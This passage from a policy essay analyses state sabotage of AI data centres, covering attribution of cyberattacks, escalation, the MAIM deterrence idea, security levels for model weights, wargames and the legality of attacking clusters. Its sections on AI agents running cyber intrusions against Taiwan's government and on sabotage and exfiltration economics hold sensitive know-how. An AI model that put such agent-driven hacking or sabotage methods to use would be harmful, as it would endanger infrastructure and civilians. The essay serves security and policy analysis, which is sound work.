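Investigators usually start by comparing the machines the hackers used and the code they left behind with those from earlier attacks. The choice of target and the hackers' working hours may suggest a country. The best evidence often comes from spying on the suspects, which is one reason governments can be more confident about who was responsible than they can publicly justify.

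| Attack | Time from discovery until the American or British government formally blamed a state | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014: hackers stole and erased company files | 25 days | The FBI said it had enough evidence to conclude that North Korea was responsible, though some outside experts doubted it |
| NotPetya, 2017: malware spread from Ukraine around the world | Nearly 8 months | Britain said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible |
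| Winter Olympics, 2018: malware disrupted the opening ceremony | 32 months | The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers |
| SolarWinds, 2020: spies got in through a software update | 4 months | The United States had "high confidence" that it was Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Viasat, 2022: an attack cut off satellite internet as Russia invaded Ukraine | 2.5 months | Britain said it was "almost certain" that Russia was responsible |

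Officials often name a suspect quickly. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack within a week of its disclosure. The next day President Trump suggested that it might have been China. In the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, the hackers planted clues pointing to North Korea, which misled some researchers at first.

These delays are long compared with an AI lead of four to nine months. A victim could act on private suspicions within days or weeks, but it might not persuade its allies until the countries' positions in the AI race had changed.

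A hacking group can also operate for years before anyone stops it. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two tools of a Chinese contractor group that had been active since May 2018. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the group worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

Contractors make it harder to tell what a government intended. *Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026) argues that Beijing has not lost control of its hackers, contrary to what some American officials believe. It says Beijing tolerates loosely supervised work by provincial offices and contractors because this lets it run many operations at once. A contractor sent to steal model weights might therefore damage a training run without orders from anyone senior. American investigators could correctly trace the damage to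 China but wrongly conclude that its leaders had decided to attack.

### What changes when AI agents do the hacking

In July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents ran on, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without saying where it came from, as Lee reports.

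An AI company can sometimes see that a customer is using its product for hacking, so the attackers' choice of model affects how easily they can be traced. Lee says operations using Chinese AI are harder to trace than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal use. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company has a record of what they asked it to do.

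Google found that automated attack tools also sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). In December the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other signs of ARTEX, an AI-powered attack tool (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Such lists help a company notice an intruder, but they are less useful for identifying the state behind it, because different groups can use the same tool. An AI agent can also work at any hour and needn't write code the way its operator does, so investigators lose some of the clues they used to get from human habits.

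The biggest change may be the speed of attacks. One group linked to China got deep into a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes, and another used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days (Sabin, 2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*). If investigators still need weeks to identify an attacker, a government could face many more attacks before it knew who carried out the first. The FBI recommends automatic containment, which would give investigators time without any retaliation.

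The attacks on European refrigeration in early November 2026 show how unclear an attacker's identity can be in the first days. Hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at dozens of grocery stores in one night. A former FBI cyber official called Russia a "reasonable first suspect", while others suggested ties to Iran. There was no clear evidence that the hackers had used AI, so this was the usual difficulty of identifying who is behind a cyberattack.

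### Whether cyberattacks lead to war

Research on cyber conflict has mostly found that states show restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict and that most incidents were limited in scale. They could count only publicly known incidents, but a cyberattack that led to a war would have been hard to miss.

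In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation. Hackers need time to gain access to a target, so a victim often can't retaliate immediately with an equally damaging cyberattack. Cyberattacks also tend to have limited and unreliable effects, which makes them poor weapons for an escalating fight. Governments prefer to keep them secret, which lets the victim respond quietly or not at all.

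The public seems to treat hacking differently too. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, asked Americans how their country should respond to various attacks. People were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

Several well-known cases fit this pattern. After Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic, but Iran did not start a war. Western governments answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its government's computers, and its prime minister said he had considered asking NATO to treat it as an attack on the whole alliance but decided against it. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United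 States launched a cyberattack on Iran instead of an air strike. The clearest exception also came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

Some states have become used to constant hacking. Taiwan counted an average of 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day against its government networks in 2025, and Lee found little real alarm there about such figures. Lee regards China's activity in those networks as espionage, so Taiwan's calm may not indicate how it would respond to destructive attacks.

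### Whether restraint would last in a race for survival

States may have responded to past cyberattacks with restraint because the attacks did too little harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely failed to affect the overall course of a conflict. The main constraint was a shortage of expert hackers, which Sulmeyer expects AI to ease. If it does, states' past restraint was a response to weaker cyberattacks than those to come.

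A victim's reaction to losing an AI cluster probably depends on how long the loss lasts. A state leading in AI that can restart from a checkpoint after ten days is still ahead and has much to lose in a war. It would have much less reason for restraint if the attack destroyed equipment it couldn't replace, or if hackers kept coming back and its lead was disappearing. An attack on inference could be more dangerous than one on training if the victim's armed forces relied on the models, because commanders might think someone was blinding them before a larger attack.

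RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do best by cooperating but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. In the basic version of the game, both countries choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeating the game, adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, or allowing preemptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

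No such exchange of sabotage has become public, perhaps because each side fears that the other would identify it. Some invented numbers show how much that fear can do. Suppose each state gets 3 a year while both hold back. A state that sabotages its rival once gets 4 that year. If the rival identifies it, the two sabotage each other from then on, and each gets only 2 a year. With a chance *q* of identification and *n* years of the race left, the saboteur gains 1 now and expects to lose *q* × *n* later, so holding back is better if:

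*q* × *n* > 1

If the chance of identification is 25%, restraint is worthwhile only if the race will last more than four more years. If leaders think somebody will win within two years, the chance must be above 50% for restraint to be worthwhile. Restraint is therefore weakest just before a breakthrough that might be decisive, which is when MAIM predicts sabotage. Better attribution would also do less to encourage restraint at that point.

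Governments could still talk to each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. An existing channel would let a victim ask for an explanation before retaliating, but this would help only if the victim believed the answer.

### Civilians who use the same clusters

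A large data centre may train a frontier model in one hall and run hospital software in the next. If the training run uses a fifth of the site's computing, cutting the site's power also stops the other four fifths. Hacking has an advantage over missiles because hackers who reached only the training software could spare the site's other users. They would lose that advantage if they attacked the site's shared management software, power or cooling.

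Harm can also spread well beyond the target. NotPetya mainly targeted Ukraine, but it got into multinational companies' networks and disrupted shipping and drug manufacturing. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Sabin reports that French authorities said blood banks were among the victims of the refrigeration attacks. Whoever attacked the grocery stores may not have known or cared that blood banks would lose cooling too.

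Civilian harm would make a crisis harder to contain. A government can't hide a failure in hospitals or payments the way it can hide a spoiled training run, and deaths would create pressure to respond before investigators had finished. A big cluster's customers may also live in many countries, so an attack meant for one rival could bring others into the dispute.

### What exercises have found

Researchers have no real crisis to study, so they have asked people to simulate one. RAND runs a series of these exercises called Day After AGI, which Rich Girven of RAND describes as a way to bring structured feedback to a "policy domain that is still largely speculative".

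Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first received intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support after passing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

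Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage. Those most worried about falling behind favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those most worried about safety would have given up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Participants who wanted the most aggressive response would also have had to bypass the government's usual procedures, which might help catch a mistake.

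Attribution was a major concern in another RAND exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Over four runs, participants found that shaping a response required knowing who was responsible. They prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

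The tabletop games that MIRI's essay describes tested sabotage of a rival's clusters more directly than either exercise did. In those games, secret attacks slowed both countries but stopped neither. That result fits the estimates of delay from hacking, but the games' designers had to decide how much damage each attack did. If they had made sabotage twice as effective, the players might have stopped each other.

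In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a simulation with Chinese and American participants in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Moving a training run to a better-protected site could cause the same misunderstanding. The owner would regard the move as defensive, but a rival might think the final sprint in AI development had begun.

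Small changes to a game's design can affect its outcome as much as the players do. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. Earlier research had led them to expect escalation, but the states avoided war, and did so again in a second game after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own aims in both games. For a third, League and Dawson gave the side with the new weapons an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Such an instruction could determine how aggressive a player is before the game begins.

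The number of runs is also far too small to estimate the chance of war. Suppose that none of six runs ends in war. If the true chance of war in each run were 39%, a result that peaceful would still occur about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.39)^6 = about 0.05

Six peaceful games are therefore too few to rule out a chance of war above one in three, even among players who know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

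## Can defences close the opening, and would that make conflict less likely?

Nobody can predict how a state would respond to losing a cluster, so it is safer if an attack on one achieves little. Some useful defences are cheap, such as checkpoints that nobody can delete. Defences against the most capable states are years away, would cost tens of billions of dollars, and might alarm the rivals they are meant to keep out.

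### Protecting the results of a training run

A company can set its cluster to run only software with a valid digital signature, which shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. If an intruder alters the training software, the machines won't load it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for every machine that handles protected model weights, and would require two people to approve critical operations. But a disloyal engineer might still get a harmful change approved and signed if a colleague took it for a bug fix.

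Repeating a sample of the calculations on other machines can catch some tampering that these checks miss. If someone has corrupted 1% of the steps in a run and the company repeats 300 steps chosen at random, the chance that its sample includes at least one corrupted step is:

1 − 0.99^300 = about 95%

In a run of 300,000 steps, this adds 0.1% to the computing bill. The other machines need software written by a separate team, because a flaw in shared code would give the same wrong answer twice. Companies already have a reason to pay for such checks, because chips can miscalculate. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, recommends software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to guard against these errors.

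A company can keep old checkpoints in storage that even its own administrators cannot alter for a set period, so that it still has a clean one if it discovers tampering late. If each checkpoint takes up 15 terabytes, keeping one from every day of a 90-day run would require 1,350 terabytes, which would cost $27,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Losing ten days' work on 20,000 chips cost $9.6 million in the earlier example, so saving on storage is a poor reason to delete old checkpoints.

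Poisoned training data is harder to stop. Thiergart and colleagues propose quarantining all outside data until software and people have screened it, but they concede that no known method reliably detects poisoning by a sophisticated attacker.

They would also sort employees into five levels, with the deepest vetting for those closest to the models. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres.

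### Keeping the computers running

A data centre's building control systems should have their own network that hackers can't reach from the internet or the company's office computers. Staff also need manual controls, and the equipment needs cut-offs that work without the network, because chips can overheat within minutes of losing cooling.

Spare equipment helps, but duplicating everything is expensive. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one with a second set of power, cooling and AI hardware. For a site like New Carlisle, that could cost another $35 billion. Backup pumps and generators cost far less, but they need different control software from the main ones. If two cooling systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.01% as long as they fail independently, but a single attack could stop both if they run the same software.

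Using several sites protects an inference service better than it protects a training run, but operators have little spare capacity to move to. The American Security Project puts data centre availability in the United States at about 1%. It also cites an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, mainly because of electricity constraints.

Companies also need to practise recovery, including the decision to stop work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 20,000 chips for four hours costs $160,000, much less than letting an intruder corrupt another week of training. A company would be less likely to hesitate if it had decided beforehand who could order a pause.

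### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranked protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
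| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

RAND has since worked on a detailed standard for level 3, which was on the programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026). A separate non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, is working on the highest level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers among the task force's participants.

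In March 2026 the task force published a draft by Thiergart and colleagues. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and more secure chips.

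At level 5, a company would do its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. It would keep the model weights in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave them. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take:

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

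### Where protection against theft does not stop sabotage

This limit makes a model much harder to steal but does almost nothing to stop someone from destroying it, because an intruder can erase the weights without moving them anywhere. Similarly, encrypting data until it is inside the chip stops a thief from reading it, but doesn't stop a saboteur from cutting off the cooling.

Some protection against theft may even make sabotage easier. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one building and have staff carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. They admit that this might rule out training one model across several sites. Storing checkpoints elsewhere would also be slower. If staff moved a copy once a day, an attack that destroyed the building could wipe out a day's training, even if the cluster saved a checkpoint every hour.

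Thiergart and colleagues also set different construction rules depending on whether a company is worried only about theft or about sabotage as well. They base the rules on American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

### Where the leading companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly security level 3, which should stop criminals but not states. This is an outside estimate, and companies reveal too little for anyone to check it.

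In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had misused an access key to run models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took model weights or breached the company's core networks.

Anthropic has published more about its plans than most AI developers. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would slow its staff, and it planned to run some inference in isolation soon. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. The company says it cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

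Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from an approved set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the check is meant to expose attackers who modify a model after training. The check wouldn't reveal sabotage during training, because the approved weights would already contain the fault.

Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for most of its planned security improvements is July 2027, and level 5 is further off. If Anthropic is right about the pace of AI, its models could become worth a top-priority attack before anyone can protect them against it.

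In 2025, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the US government to own the facilities and to begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for enough security themselves because much of the harm from an attack would fall on others and heavy spending would put a company behind its competitors.

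### How exposed American data centres are

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an April 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The study describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the study, visited a large data centre with former special forces members and interviewed officials and operators. They heard of one failed attack on a component whose loss would have closed a similar site for months.

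The public version leaves out how the $20,000 attack would work, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves hacking or how likely it is to succeed. The account of the failed attack is also second-hand. But the explanation for the long outage is plausible. Many critical parts come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists, and the Harrises expect that China would delay deliveries if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

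If waiting for parts is the main problem, spares are a good answer. A $2 billion data centre that lasts five years loses about $200 million of its value in a six-month outage. If a $5 million spare would prevent this, it is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above:

$5 million ÷ $200 million = 2.5%

The American Security Project's study has better evidence of what states have already done. It cites a February 2024 report by the US cyber agency CISA that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. CISA believed they meant to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 victims, including a small Massachusetts power and water utility whose network the hackers were in for ten months. Even a well-defended AI cluster stops if its utility fails and its own backup runs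 out, though this evidence doesn't show that China has broken into one.

The study's cost estimates are much weaker. It says the United States needs at least $500 billion more for AI computing and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030. For the first figure it cites a report by the consultancy Bain, and for the second a commercial guide to data centre prices. Two billion dollars would fall far short of the cost of the facilities Nevo describes.

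### What governments have done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's draft for comment. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves power, cooling, staff and the building to separate work, so it does not yet deal with several of the easiest ways to stop a cluster.

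Data centres are not among the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is in charge of protecting them, according to the American Security Project, which wants them added as a seventeenth. CISA had planned to study how data centre failures could spread to services such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted that work in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Congress has ordered a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

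Other governments have relied more on regulation. The UK classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and has since worked on cybersecurity rules for them. The EU's NIS2 directive requires data centre operators to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents quickly. Lee (2025) notes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires data centres to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats. These rules should improve ordinary security, but none requires anything like level 5.

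### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, so a lot depends on who gets the best models first. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Some security experts wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it, according to Fortune (2026). That would have helped attackers as well as defenders outside the programme.

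In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and others said this "defenders' window" should be used quickly and predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks in the following months (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A joint Five Eyes statement in June had likewise put the timeline at months rather than years (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

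Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI already lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources. Anthropic considers this a bigger risk than AI writing large numbers of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. But the best state hackers are the least likely to appear in such reports.

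AI can also find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects any system now in use.

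A weak signature scheme could let a saboteur forge a signature on altered software, and a cluster that relies on signatures to reject such software would then accept it. AI helped defenders by exposing a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme before any working system depended on it.

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw and companies needed 30 days to fix it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to six days and the companies' time to 15, a system that used to be safe is exposed for nine days. AI companies can probably fix their own software quickly because they have the best models and many engineers, but a small water utility has neither. AI may therefore make the training software harder to attack while leaving the services that a cluster relies on more exposed.

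### Whether hardening would calm a rival

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller expect resilience to make sabotage pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavy protection would hide a rival's progress and leave frightened states with missile strikes as their only option. Either outcome is possible, depending on how frightened the rival is.

Imagine a state for which a hacking attempt costs 5 and has a 50% chance of stopping its rival's project. A missile strike has a 60% chance but costs 60, mainly because of the risk of war. Hardening then cuts the hackers' chance to 10% and leaves the missiles' chance unchanged. The expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the value of stopping the project, minus the cost:

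| Value of stopping the project | Hacking before hardening | Hacking after hardening | Missiles | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −1 | −36 | Changes from hacking to doing nothing |
| 200 | 95 | 15 | 60 | Changes from hacking to missiles |

Hardening data centres against cyberattack makes a mildly worried state less likely to attack, but it makes a desperate one more likely to switch from hacking to missile strikes. If the penalty to the attacker for a missile strike rises from 60 to 200, as it might against a nuclear power, the desperate state keeps hacking, with little chance of success. The case for hardening is therefore stronger for data centres in the United States and China than for those in the Gulf, which Iran has already shown it is willing to bomb.

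Protected checkpoints, repeated calculations and spare cooling make an attack less rewarding without hiding progress, so a company could adopt them without much risk of alarming anyone. Air gaps and stricter vetting offer the best protection against capable hackers, which makes them harder to avoid, but they also shut out spies who might have told a rival that it had nothing to fear. Governments might therefore have to replace what spies used to learn with inspections or published information.

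The timing of hardening could also make conflict more likely. Thiergart and colleagues see level 5 as mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, which is close to the red line in the MAIM proposal. If a company switched to level 5 only at that point, a rival could infer that the line was near and would have a reason to attack at once, before the six-month switch was complete. The ABM Treaty was meant to avoid the same danger with missile shields. Hardening earlier, and at many sites, would reveal less, but companies would have to pay for it before they were sure they needed it.

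History offers some support to both sides. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and in 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's programme was nearing a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. Israel held back at the time, but the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each hardened their missile silos without provoking an attack, but both had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Iran did not.

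Better evidence could come from exercises that change only the level of protection. Hendrycks and Khoja's fear would look justified if teams facing a hardened cluster chose missiles more often than teams facing an exposed one, while Mazarr's view would look justified if they mostly gave up on sabotage. Real behaviour would be more convincing, and as American companies strengthen their defences, intelligence agencies could look for signs that China is preparing physical attacks or that its hackers are turning to easier targets such as power and water utilities. It would also help to know whether China could still judge American progress after its spies lost access.

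## What international law and agreed norms say

No treaty deals specifically with sabotaging another country's AI. General international law probably forbids destroying another country's equipment in peacetime, but states disagree about whether it forbids quietly spoiling a training run. In war, whether a data centre can lawfully be attacked depends mostly on whether it is helping the enemy's forces. No international police force enforces these rules, so they matter mainly because they affect how other governments respond, for example whether allies join in sanctions and whether the victim can justify retaliating.

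### Peacetime rules

The UN Charter of 1945 bans the threat or use of force against another state. Two other rules apply to acts short of force. Non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters that state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Sovereignty gives each state authority over its own territory, including privately owned computers there.

The best-known guide to applying these rules to hacking is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It binds nobody, and it records many disagreements among the lawyers. The table gives a rough reading of the law for three kinds of sabotage:

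| | Breach of sovereignty? | Unlawful intervention? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quietly spoiled training run | Disputed | Only if it coerces the state | Almost certainly not |
| A week-long outage | Probably, if the systems need repair | Possibly | Only if the consequences are very severe |
| Destroyed cooling equipment | Yes, if sovereignty is a binding rule | Possibly | Probably |

The first column depends on whether a state can break international law by violating sovereignty alone. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, described sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules and said he could find no specific ban on cyber activity beyond the rule against intervention. The Pentagon's top lawyer came close to the same view in 2020. France's defence ministry took the opposite position in 2019, saying that another state could violate French sovereignty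 just by penetrating French systems. The African Union adopted a similarly strict position in 2024, and China also reads sovereignty over its networks broadly.

If the United States spoiled a Chinese training run, China would probably call it a breach of sovereignty, and the United States could answer that no such rule exists. The United States would then find it awkward to complain if China did the same to an American run.

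Even lawyers who accept the rule disagree about what violates it. The Tallinn experts agreed that physical damage does, and most would include a loss of function that requires repairs or new parts. They could not agree about operations that only alter data, such as spoiling a training run.

Intervention requires coercion. A state that keeps shutting down clusters until its rival abandons a line of research is clearly coercing it, but a saboteur who secretly slows a rival down may not be forcing its government to decide anything. The open escalation that "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends under MAIM would therefore be easier to condemn as intervention than the secret sabotage that the paper aims to make more orderly.

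To judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force, the *Tallinn Manual* compares its scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. By this test, destroying pumps by hacking is much like destroying them with explosives. The manual's first edition reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, the graver category that permits self-defence. The Netherlands has left open whether very serious economic harm could count as force. If it does, freezing a country's payments for a week might qualify, but disabling a training cluster for a week probably wouldn't.

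### Could a state plead self-defence against an AI project?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted a limit, and no treaty caps how capable a country's AI may be. Hendrycks and Khoja nonetheless regard sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defence, because they think such a bid can be considered an act of war.

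Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test, from a British raid on an American ship in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser test, under which a state may act when its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would lose its last chance to defend itself effectively if it waited.

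A state following MAIM could plausibly meet the second half of that test, because a finished superintelligence might be impossible to stop. The first half is harder to meet, because being close to completing a powerful AI does not show that a rival has decided to attack anyone. The rival may only want to sell it. The threatened state would need evidence of a plan to attack, such as orders to use the AI to disable its nuclear forces.

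Israel made a similar argument after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it claimed to be acting in collective self-defence with Israel, and the Council did not condemn it. The lack of condemnation offers some support for Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that governments will come to accept sabotage of AI projects, but it is weak evidence about the law because the United States can veto Council resolutions.

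Sabotage that falls short of force doesn't need to qualify as self-defence, but it still needs a justification if it breaks another rule. One possible justification is that it is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act intended to make another state stop breaking international law. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and can only target a state that has already breached international law, which building an AI doesn't do. A state whose clusters had been unlawfully sabotaged, by contrast, could take countermeasures if it had identified the state responsible.

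Necessity may be a better argument for the saboteur. A state can plead it when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the danger it described was too uncertain. Experts disagree much more about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence than engineers did about the Danube, so a plea based on that fear would probably be harder to sustain. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to cause the danger, which would be a problem for any government racing to build superintelligence itself. And necessity cannot excuse the use of force.

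The Charter's ban on force also covers threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government might therefore break the law just by publicly promising to bomb any data centre conducting an intelligence recursion. A threat to corrupt the training run would not be a threat of force, so the law gives states that follow MAIM a reason to rely on its less escalatory measures.

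### When a data centre is a lawful target in war

Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict determines what they may attack, whoever started the war. Neither side may attack civilian objects, meaning any object that is not a military objective. A data centre is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

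According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the first part of this test is fairly easy to meet. A data center that stores intelligence or runs military AI would meet it, but one that keeps personnel records for park rangers would not. The second part is harder to meet because a merely possible advantage doesn't count.

Under the same analysis, a data centre is not a target just because it trained a military model in the past. If an army already runs the model elsewhere, bombing the cluster that trained it won't deprive the army of the model. The cluster could become a target if it was updating the model, or if the army definitely intended to use it for military work. The clearest case of a target is an inference cluster that is helping to choose what to attack. A company training a commercial model is much harder to fit into the definition, even if an opposing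 state fears what the model might one day do for an army.

An attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must normally presume that it is. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before attacking.

Lawyers differ over how strongly to condemn those strikes. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls them likely war crimes. Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very probably purely civilian, which would make the strike unlawful. Just Security gives no final verdict because nobody has shown publicly whether armed forces were using the sites. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. But AI for fast-moving operations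 works better when hosted near the fighting. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) says that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces find and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

Iran therefore had some reason for suspicion, but that isn't enough to justify the strikes, which look unlawful on the public evidence. Calling them war crimes would also require evidence of what the commanders knew. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, but find too little information to judge whether that was lawful.

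The same tests apply to Russia and Ukraine, which are both parties to the 1977 treaty that prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine described its strikes on Yandex as retaliation, but the treaty means that retaliation is not a legal defence. The strikes were therefore lawful only if the sites were military objectives. States have long disagreed about economic targets, which could include a data centre that holds tax records. The United States thinks a state may attack economic assets that sustain the enemy's war effort, while most other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) require a closer connection to the fighting.

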